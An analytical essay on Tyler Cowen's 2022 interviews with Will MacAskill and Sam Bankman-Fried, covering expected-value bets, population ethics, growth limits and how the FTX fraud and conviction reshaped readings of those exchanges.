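Size seems to be the wrong basis for Cowen's limit on moral theory. A government choosing between a vaccine that would save a million people and one that would save a billion needs no new moral theory. Cowen's own case for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* concerns a much larger scale than rent control, so if he gets off at stop 2, he has to give up much of that book's argument.

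He was more persuasive when he talked about partiality. We reason about morality as people who already care about some things more than others, he argued, and the double-or-nothing bet stakes all of those things for the sake of strangers on another Earth. This partly explains why the bet feels so different from the vaccine. But people also object to the risk, since hardly anyone would accept a 49 per cent chance of dying today for a chance to double their own lifespan.

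MacAskill thought so too. He suspected that the ordinary arithmetic of saving lives was sound and that the fault lay in expected value theory, where we trade "probability against value". The bet tests this diagnosis, which is tidier than Cowen's because it doesn't call the vaccine case into question.

### The bet at better odds

Cowen offered MacAskill the same 51/49 bet he had offered Bankman-Fried. According to *Getting on a different train*, Cowen told the essay's author that the bet came from an article by the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Cowen told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried had said yes and had added, "I want to bite this bullet". Those words are not in the transcript that Conversations with Tyler published in March. Cowen was perhaps paraphrasing from memory, but his version is blunter than the original.

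Cowen said, "I say, no way should you do it," and MacAskill's intuition was the same. He would rather keep one galaxy full of bliss than take an even chance of having all 20 billion reachable galaxies flourish, but he admitted that this was hard to defend. He couldn't reject the gamble for relying on tiny probabilities, because 51 per cent isn't tiny. He could say that extra value counts for less and less, but he thought he would then have to claim that the future is already close to the upper limit of how good things can be.

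This is a larger concession than Cowen's original bet requires. The odds favor that bet so slightly that valuing the second world a little less than the first is reason enough to refuse. Refusing the bet in the galaxy example requires a much stronger claim, that 20 billion galaxies are worth less than twice as much as one.

MacAskill said he would want much better odds before playing because he gives weight to several moral views. He said he hadn't mentioned this earlier because he knew Cowen could simply offer him those odds. Cowen then offered 90/10 odds, with the game played 200 times.

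The chance that anything survives 200 rounds is 0.9^200, or about one in 1.4 billion, and the world is more likely than not to be gone after seven. But the expected value is 1.8^200, or about 10^51 worlds. Moderately diminishing returns no longer justify refusing. A player who thinks each doubling of the world adds only 50 per cent to its value turns down the 51/49 bet but accepts the 90/10 bet in all 200 rounds. To refuse the 90/10 bet, he has to think that a doubling adds less than about 11 per cent, and Cowen could improve the odds again. So MacAskill was right that a firm refusal needs something close to a ceiling on value, although the 51/49 bet alone doesn't show this.

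MacAskill's diagnosis applies only when the 200 rounds are taken as a package. Together they offer a minute chance of an enormous prize, the sort of gamble on which he thinks expected value theory goes wrong. But each round on its own has at least a 90 per cent chance of success, so a player who ignores tiny probabilities would reject the package and still lose the world by accepting the rounds one at a time.

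Dividing our confidence among several moral theories may not help either. *Getting on a different train* argues that if we weigh each theory by our confidence in it and by how much is at stake if it is true, the theory with the largest stakes will decide what we do. Even for someone only 1 per cent confident in risk-neutral utilitarianism, 10^49 worlds would still count in favour of what it recommends. One reader commented under the essay that in MacAskill's academic work some theories' stakes can't be compared at all, so a theory we hardly believe need not determine what we do. This does keep utilitarianism from dominating, but only by not counting its stakes at their full size.

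### The repugnant conclusion

Cowen denied that probability was the common thread, and cited the repugnant conclusion as a case that doesn't involve probability. This is Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The claim follows from adding up well-being. Ten billion people at a level of 100 have a total of a trillion, and so do a hundred trillion people at 0.01, so adding one more person to the larger population gives it the higher total. Parfit described the lives in the larger world as "muzak and potatoes".

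Giving up on totals is not enough to escape. Imagine three worlds:

| World | People and their well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion |
| B | 10 billion at 100, and 9.99 trillion at 1 | 10.99 trillion |
| C | 10 trillion at 1.1 | 11 trillion |

World B is world A with extra people whose lives are worth living, and nobody is worse off, so B seems at least as good as A. World C has more well-being than B and shares it equally, so C seems better than B. Then C must be better than A, and we can make the lives in the last world as drab as we like by adding more people at a still lower level of well-being. To avoid this conclusion, we have to say that adding happy people can make a world worse, that a larger and more equal total can be worse, or that "better than" doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next.

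The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved a version of this in 1989, and other impossibility theorems followed. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, agree that avoiding the repugnant conclusion always means rejecting some very plausible principle. MacAskill told Cowen that the repugnant conclusion was the "least bad" bullet to bite in population ethics. But the philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks that much of the right answer has been in print for a long time, and he rejects the usual view that every position has counterintuitive implications.

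MacAskill's stronger point was that these problems aren't unique to utilitarianism, because every moral view has to say when it is good to create a new happy life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* also argues this. Cowen would therefore have to give up on moral consistency itself.

Cowen had addressed this question in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* (1996), which proved a theorem about theories that count total well-being as one value among several. Under such a theory, as well-being keeps growing in a society with no culture or dignity, either it eventually outweighs everything else or further additions come to count for almost nothing. A theory can avoid both results by leaving some pairs of societies unranked, which means dropping the assumption economists call universal domain. Cowen called that "a surrender, not a solution" in 1996,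 but in 2022 he told MacAskill that universal domain "doesn't really work anywhere".

Cowen had changed his mind gradually. A later draft, *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (Cowen 2001), proposes comparing only populations on a finite list, with a maximum size fixed in advance. He noticed that Pascal's wager, the St. Petersburg game and the repugnant conclusion all depend on being free to pick a bigger number whenever the last one wasn't big enough.

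MacAskill's charge of inconsistency therefore fails. Someone who declines to rank two worlds has not contradicted himself, but his theory gives no advice on choosing between them. That hardly matters for muzak and potatoes, which nobody will ever have to choose. It matters more for extinction, where refusing to compare does not help a government decide how to divide its budget.

### Whose side in a war with aliens

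In the same draft, Cowen also argued against putting a ceiling on value, because if we discovered enough people on other planets, a ceiling would make everyone on Earth worth almost nothing. He similarly asked MacAskill whether we should worry much less about existential risk here if there were plenty of intelligent aliens.

MacAskill thought a civilisation descended from humans was as likely to be worse as better than one descended from aliens. But since we see no sign of aliens, he thought we were probably alone in a very large region of space, so nobody was likely to take our place if humanity died out.

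Cowen then offered to bet 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans in a war, and said MacAskill was trying to have it both ways. MacAskill replied that he gives some weight to an impartial view, on which the two sides are equal, and some to a partial view that favours humans, so on balance he favours humans somewhat. But he would not favour them by 10,000 to 1, or take an even risk of wiping out both species to improve humanity's chances.

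Cowen's 1,000 to 1 was how sure he was of MacAskill's choice, while MacAskill was talking about how much more humans should count. Someone who thinks humans matter 1 per cent more will still side with them every time, other things being equal. So MacAskill's answer is consistent, and Cowen would have won his bet. But winning would not have shown that this partiality is justified, since people are reliably partial in ways they later regret.

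MacAskill relied on the same compromise between views when Cowen asked whether the EA movement should be against abortion. MacAskill thinks that having more happy people is good, and he seemed content to subsidise births. Cowen said that taxing people for not having children is just the reverse of a subsidy. MacAskill answered that donating to charity is good too, but it doesn't follow that we should lock up people who don't donate.

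### Growth and its ceiling

MacAskill brought up growth himself, expecting Cowen to defend it. He argued that growth has to level off, certainly within 10,000 years, so speeding it up only gets us to the plateau sooner. Changing the values that guide the future, or preventing extinction, makes a difference for as long as civilisation lasts. Reaching the plateau a century early is worth at most about a century of life at that level, far less than a small reduction in extinction risk if civilisation could last a billion years.

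Later he said that if the economy grew at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10^87 times its present size. He said there are only 10^67 atoms within 10,000 light-years, the farthest anyone could travel in that time, and that this came to about a trillion trillion (10^24) of today's economies for every atom. Two of these figures are wrong, though the errors don't affect the argument. The economy would reach 10^86 times its present size, and the number of today's economies per atom would be 10^19, or 10^20 using his own figures.

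Holden Karnofsky had made this argument a year earlier in *This Can't Go On*, where he calculated that 8,200 years of 2 per cent growth would multiply the economy by 3 × 10^70, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. His conclusion was broader than MacAskill's. He thought growth might stagnate, but it might also explode first, perhaps because of AI, or end in a collapse.

Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that value doesn't have to use up matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. In a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he imagined that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as the world's annual output, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person enjoying a year of such seconds. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would pass even that total in about 9,150 years. He conceded that this did not prove such growth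 impossible.

It also doesn't rule out slower growth. *This Can Go On, pt. 2*, a reply on the Progress Forum, defends a "simmer scenario" in which growth slows but remains significant for thousands of years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the economy would be about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 years, which exceeds no obvious limit. But it would reach Karnofsky's 10^70 in about 160,000 years, so MacAskill's point still holds on the timescales that interest him.

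Cowen answered that growth today builds better institutions, which reduce existential risk. He said no country with a poor growth record could fight off a real threat to humanity. MacAskill called this a different argument and partly accepted it. Growth, trust, democracy and good institutions have gone together for 200 years, and he thought that at some margin longtermism turns into simply "building a flourishing society". He still thought targeted work could probably do better.

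Cowen's argument is incomplete, given his own earlier views. In 2018 he had said that command of more energy brings stronger weapons, and rich countries built the first nuclear ones. Growth increases both the danger and the means of defence, and he gave no reason to think that the defence comes first.

The two also disagreed about how well anyone can aim at the distant future. Cowen asked whether people ever know they are living at a turning point, and doubted that many in 1720 foresaw the Industrial Revolution. MacAskill thought today's unusually fast growth was a good reason to suspect that we are living at one. But he said it was quite likely that in a century people would look back on today's worries about AI and bioweapons as he looks back on John Stuart Mill's wish to keep British coal in the ground for future generations. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will MacAskill*, from the same summer,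 he added that Mill's campaign for votes for women had held up much better. He also said there it might take a thousand years to find out whether he or Cowen was right, though longtermists could earn some credit sooner by making measurable forecasts about AI and biotechnology and then visibly reducing the risks.

### Optimisation and culture

Near the end, Cowen said his biggest difference with EA might be that its discussions always seemed to be about optimising, such as working out how many chickens are worth a cow. He said that so much depends on culture, which is messy and hard to optimise. He would rather the movement's bright young people worked on improving institutions and management everywhere.

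MacAskill said he thought he would surprise Cowen by agreeing that a movement full of people with scientific training will tend to look for technological fixes and neglect "mushy things" like institutions and culture. He had come to care much more about culture in recent years, after reading history and the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. He described EA itself as a cultural innovation, comparable to the habit of experiment that produced the scientific revolution. But he argued that technology can sometimes solve a social problem. For example, early detection of new diseases might stop an engineered pandemic. He also thought the complaint about measurement was a straw man, because trying to do the most good doesn't require measuring everything.

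MacAskill had been stricter about measurement earlier, when Cowen defended gifts to the opera. "You've got to just show me the numbers," he said, though he would accept a generous guess at how many people a production reaches and how much it improves what they do with their lives. Cowen replied that no single performance matters much, but that a network of opera houses keeps alive ideals of liberty and the exalted. MacAskill said that if one more production makes no difference, opera already has enough money, just as one more vote is wasted on a candidate who is certain to win.

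That is right for a single donor. It would not end opera either, because each closure would make the remaining opera houses matter more and give donors a reason to return. But donors would have to notice in time, and Cowen's point was that nobody can measure what opera does for people thirty years later. MacAskill conceded that EA had paid too little attention to culture, but not that culture should be exempt from the comparison with bed nets.

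Cowen ended by asking MacAskill what he would do next. MacAskill had been helping Bankman-Fried launch the Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaking arm of FTX's foundation, and said it had moved about $140 million so far that year. He said he might keep working on that, help found a university for talented students from places such as rural India, or go back to writing books and promoting ideas, which he "truly" loved.

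## After FTX collapsed: how the two interviews were reread

In early November 2022, after reports that Alameda's finances were shaky, FTX's customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars and found that the exchange didn't have their money, much of which had gone to Alameda. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. According to Burja's *What the collapse of FTX means for effective altruism*, the fund had committed over $160 million in grants that year, and the staff warned that it would probably fail to pay many of them.

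Bankman-Fried stole $8 billion, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026). A New York jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. He appealed, arguing that Kaplan's rulings had kept him from presenting a full defence. On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, as ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026) records. The court called the government's evidence "conservatively stated, robust", AP (2026) reports. In April, Kaplan had rejected a separate motion for a new trial, which Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) calls "do-it-yourself". One of Bankman-Fried's few remaining options was a presidential pardon, for which he had applied days before the appeal ruling,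 according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026).

### Cowen looks back

In November, Cowen reprinted the passages on stablecoins, hidden leverage and Dogecoin from his interview, without comment, in a Marginal Revolution post called "Redux, my CWT with SBF" (2022). He left out the double-or-nothing bet, as he had when he announced the episode in March. Others thought the bet was the part that mattered. *What Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall means for effective altruism* (2022), published on 17 November, opened with it, and a clip of the exchange spread widely online.

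Cowen and his producer, Jeff Holmes, recorded their year-end episode on 14 December, after police in the Bahamas had arrested Bankman-Fried. In that episode of Conversations with Tyler (2022), Cowen said he was very pleased to have had "the insight to ask him exactly that question". He remembered Bankman-Fried answering immediately, "Yes, I feel strongly about this." In the transcript, Bankman-Fried expresses strong feelings about risk neutrality, not the bet, and the November article describes him umming and ahhing, so Cowen's retelling makes him sound more eager than he was.

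A listener asked whether the answer had struck Cowen as a red flag at the time. Cowen said he had already found something reckless in the plan for FTX to become the exchange for everything, and that the interview made him less optimistic about Bankman-Fried's prospects. He had privately predicted that regulators would eventually shut FTX down and its value would fall to about zero. Its value did fall to about zero, but a run by customers brought it down before regulators did. He admitted that he had no sense of what was going on underneath. He thought "fraud" was "too simple a word" for it and settled on "shenanigans", though a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

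Cowen also reproached himself for missing a remark about Elon Musk. He remembered Bankman-Fried saying that Musk's greatest achievement was the Tesla brand, and now took this to mean that a company can get by on its image. Bankman-Fried had actually praised the ticker, TSLA, as a product that people want to own whatever the company earns. That is closer to what went wrong, because Alameda's assets included a great deal of FTT, a token that FTX had issued itself, and they lost value when people stopped wanting the token.

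Holmes recalled Bankman-Fried's point about the scarcity of people who can make things happen, and observed that FTX had been an operational mess. Cowen agreed, and said Bankman-Fried had understood that scarcity better than he realised. Neither man mentioned ChatGPT, which was then two weeks old. The year's most downloaded episode was the interview with the economist Thomas Piketty, though Cowen had thought it might be the one with Bankman-Fried.

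### The risk to the Future Fund

Cowen made his sharpest comment on the collapse in a three-paragraph Marginal Revolution post, *A simple point about existential risk* (2022). He wrote that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. This made him sceptical that they could predict existential risks in far more complex and distant systems. He added that many of the real sources of such risk come down to "hubris and human frailty", and that he would rather invest in talent and good institutions than in fine-tuned predictions.

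Many effective altruists thought this was a play on words, since the end of a foundation and the end of humanity share little except the name. One parody imagined a climatologist who claims to predict temperatures up to 2200 but didn't foresee a mass shooting in his own neighbourhood. Others argued that nobody at the fund had made a bad forecast about FTX, because nobody had thought to make one, whereas longtermists had spent years forecasting pandemics and AI. Cowen's defenders answered that general competence carries over from one subject to another, so we should trust an organisation's flood research a little less if it builds its headquarters on a flood plain and buys no insurance.

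How much the missed fraud should lower our trust in the Future Fund's judgment of extinction risk depends on how many competent people would have made the same mistake. Professional investors had put about $2 billion into FTX and missed the fraud too. In *If Professional Investors Missed This* (2022), Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist, argued that the supposed red flags, such as young founders and an office in the Bahamas, were reasons for scrutiny but not strong signs of fraud. If 95 per cent of groups that are good at judging extinction risk would have missed it, and 99 per cent of groups that are bad at it, then someone who thought the Future Fund equally likely to be good or bad should now be 51 per cent sure that it was bad. Cowen's argument is therefore valid, but it changes the estimate by only about one percentage point.

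It works better as a criticism of how the fund planned. Even without suspecting a crime, people could have seen that a fortune made in crypto might disappear. In the April interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Bankman-Fried for the odds that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion because things fell apart. Bankman-Fried said less than 10 per cent, and that "something real bad would have to happen". So the two men did consider the possibility, but the estimate came from the person with the most reason to make it low.

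Cowen's remark about human frailty also holds up against the replies. Misjudging a donor has no bearing on forecasts of catastrophe that depend on physics or biology. It is more relevant to forecasts that depend on whether the people who run a laboratory or an AI company will keep their promises when doing so goes against their interests. But the same test would apply to Cowen, who had questioned Bankman-Fried for an hour, asked where the hidden leverage was, and missed it as well.

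In another November post on Marginal Revolution, "Is the EA movement dead?", Cowen answered "No." He noted that Open Philanthropy had spent over $400 million in 2021, and said that in his experience money was not what drew talented young people to the movement. In December he added that libertarian ideas had been strongest in the 1970s, when they had little money behind them but had Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick.

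### Coin flips in court

Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and had at times been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, pleaded guilty and testified against him in October 2023. She told the jury he had said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. This is Cowen's game with a fair coin and a slightly larger prize. Bankman-Fried said this in private, which suggests that Cowen had not simply cornered him with clever questions.

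Kaplan cited the coin flip at the sentencing as a sign of how Bankman-Fried approached risk in general. He thought Bankman-Fried had weighed the consequences of getting caught, discounted by their probability, against the gain from getting away with it. Economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s have assumed that ordinary criminals reason this way, and doing so requires no opinion about the value of a second Earth.

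The defence pointed out that customers were likely to get their money back. The bankruptcy lawyers recovered enough to repay most of them the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the filing, partly because some of Bankman-Fried's investments rose in value. Kaplan replied that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins does not get a lighter sentence for repaying his victim. Someone who judges acts only by their results would find it harder to make that argument.

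### Explaining the fraud

Some critics blamed the philosophy directly. The Intrinsic Perspective's *FTX* called Bankman-Fried the Frankenstein's monster of effective altruism, a man who had embraced its hardcore ideals. Cook, in *Will the 'effective altruism' movement go up in smoke along with FTX?*, concluded that "ethics is not the result of calculated consequences" and hoped people would stop using utilitarianism as a guide to life. But Cook also called Bankman-Fried a charlatan who talked incoherently about effective altruism, and if he was only pretending to hold the theory, his crimes are poor evidence against it.

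Cowen criticized both effective altruism and the rush to condemn it. In a November 2022 post on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that anyone whose first response was to condemn EA, utilitarianism or crypto was showing "a kind of red flag", even if the conclusion was correct. He suggested asking instead which 19th-century novel the story most resembled, or which parts of Bankman-Fried's worldview would end up undervalued. Soon afterwards, he listed common-sense morality among the things that had risen in status and effective altruism among those that had fallen, noting that prizing expected value and "scope sensitivity" (caring a hundred times as much about a problem a hundred times as big) "leads people violently astray".

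There is good evidence that Bankman-Fried believed in risk neutrality, but risk neutrality doesn't by itself justify theft. A risk-neutral trader who bets only his own money eventually goes bankrupt and harms few other people. To do what Bankman-Fried did at FTX, a trader must also believe that he may bet other people's money if the expected value is high enough. Cowen's bet includes this assumption, since the player gambles with eight billion people's lives without their consent.

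Others thought the fraud was ordinary and the philosophy incidental. Bankman-Fried's conduct fits this view well. According to AP's summary of the appeal ruling, he reassured customers while moving billions for his own use and falsified records to hide it, much as other embezzlers have. When a Vox reporter asked him that November whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, he said yes, though he later claimed he had meant corporate public relations.

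*Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that Sam Bankman-Fried had professed devotion to the heroine of Naomi Novik's fantasy novels instead of to effective altruism, and had given $140 million to causes that suited her. It argues that he would still have given less than FTX spent on e-sports naming rights, and that people would have trusted him for the same reasons as before, such as FTX's claim to be the first crypto exchange with properly audited accounts.

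That is probably true of the customers, but not of the people who got Bankman-Fried started. Burja quotes Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering, who said Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA" because all of its first employees and funding came from the movement. Novik's readers would have been less likely to staff and fund a trading firm. The thought experiment also addresses why people trusted Bankman-Fried, not why he betrayed them.

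A third explanation is that he had the usual motives but his ethics removed a restraint that might have stopped him. *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) comes close to this. It blames an immature and myopic culture that "enabled" him and Ellison, rather than longtermism or the idea of earning money to give away, and argues that the movement should become much more averse to risk. The best evidence for this explanation again comes from Ellison, who testified a year later that Bankman-Fried thought attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds didn't work, and that the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. Most utilitarians keep such rules because they distrust their own calculations, particularly when they stand to gain, but he had apparently rejected that precaution.

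Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence when she said this, and we can't know what Bankman-Fried would have done with a different philosophy. Thousands of effective altruists heard the same arguments and stole nothing, but hardly any of them ever controlled $8 billion of other people's money. On what we know, the third explanation seems the most likely, because it accounts for the ordinary lies and false records as well as for what he said about the coin.

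### MacAskill's account

MacAskill had more to answer for than Cowen. According to Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), he had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a student who wanted to work on animal welfare, and persuaded him that he could do more good by earning a fortune and donating it. On 11 November 2022, MacAskill tweeted that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed the movement too. He wrote that effective altruists had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and that Bankman-Fried "must have thought he was above such considerations". He added that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means.

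Peter Singer, whose work did most to inspire effective altruism, also defended it after the collapse, but according to the summary of his article in Project Syndicate's *Faking It, Making It, Losing It*, the end sometimes does justify the means. That is the more natural position for a utilitarian. MacAskill can take the stricter view because he only partly believes in utilitarianism, as he had explained to Cowen in July.

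Cowen expected this kind of response and found it boring. He predicted that effective altruists would "scurry" to associate themselves with virtue ethics, which judges people by their character. He objected that common-sense morality, as represented by somebody's grandmother, doesn't tell you to fly to Africa to save starving children either. But someone can follow the grandmother's rule against stealing and still give far more to strangers than she would.

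Years later, when Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, asked whether the case had changed his mind about money corrupting idealistic people, MacAskill said it had. He called his part in introducing Bankman-Fried to effective altruism "a matter of great shame" and blamed "the corruption of power and success". In his experience, people who get rich by making bets that everyone else thinks foolish find it hard not to start thinking that they are God. He also thought Bankman-Fried had been extremely arrogant and overconfident to begin with. Mounk cited the forecaster Nate Silver's related point that anyone who reaches the final table of a poker championship has won several very large gambles and will tend to credit skill for what was partly luck. If 840 people each played Cowen's game with their own savings, about one would be left after ten rounds, with 1,024 times as much money,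 and would tend to credit their own judgement for the result.

MacAskill's explanation is plausible, but the dates don't fit it well. According to trial testimony, FTX's programmers secretly gave Alameda the ability to run up a negative balance in the summer of 2019, a few months after the exchange opened. Bankman-Fried had made money by then, but he had nowhere near the fame and power that MacAskill describes. The explanation also leaves out moral theory, and MacAskill is not a neutral judge of whether the ideas he taught did any damage. He is still right that we should never assume a good person will act well when given great power and temptation, and should rely on oversight and institutional checks instead. Cowen had argued for good institutions in both July and November 2022.

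### Two archives

Both podcasts kept their interviews with Bankman-Fried online. On 17 November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note above its transcript, admitting that the episode had treated his career as one to admire. "To say the least, we no longer endorse that," the organisation wrote, linking to a longer statement. It left the interview itself unchanged, including Bankman-Fried's remark that keeping the company from becoming "a shitshow" was probably his biggest job.

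The page at Conversations with Tyler had no such note on 1 September 2026. It still said that Bankman-Fried "has set himself apart" and had become a leading practitioner of effective altruism, under the tagline "Coordinators are that which is scarce." The two organisations owed their audiences somewhat different things, because 80,000 Hours gives career advice and had held him up as a model, while Cowen interviews all sorts of people without recommending that anyone imitate them. Leaving the page as it was also has some value, because it shows how Bankman-Fried looked to intelligent people in March 2022. But 80,000 Hours preserved its transcript too, and a dated line at the top of Cowen's page would have told new visitors what happened next.
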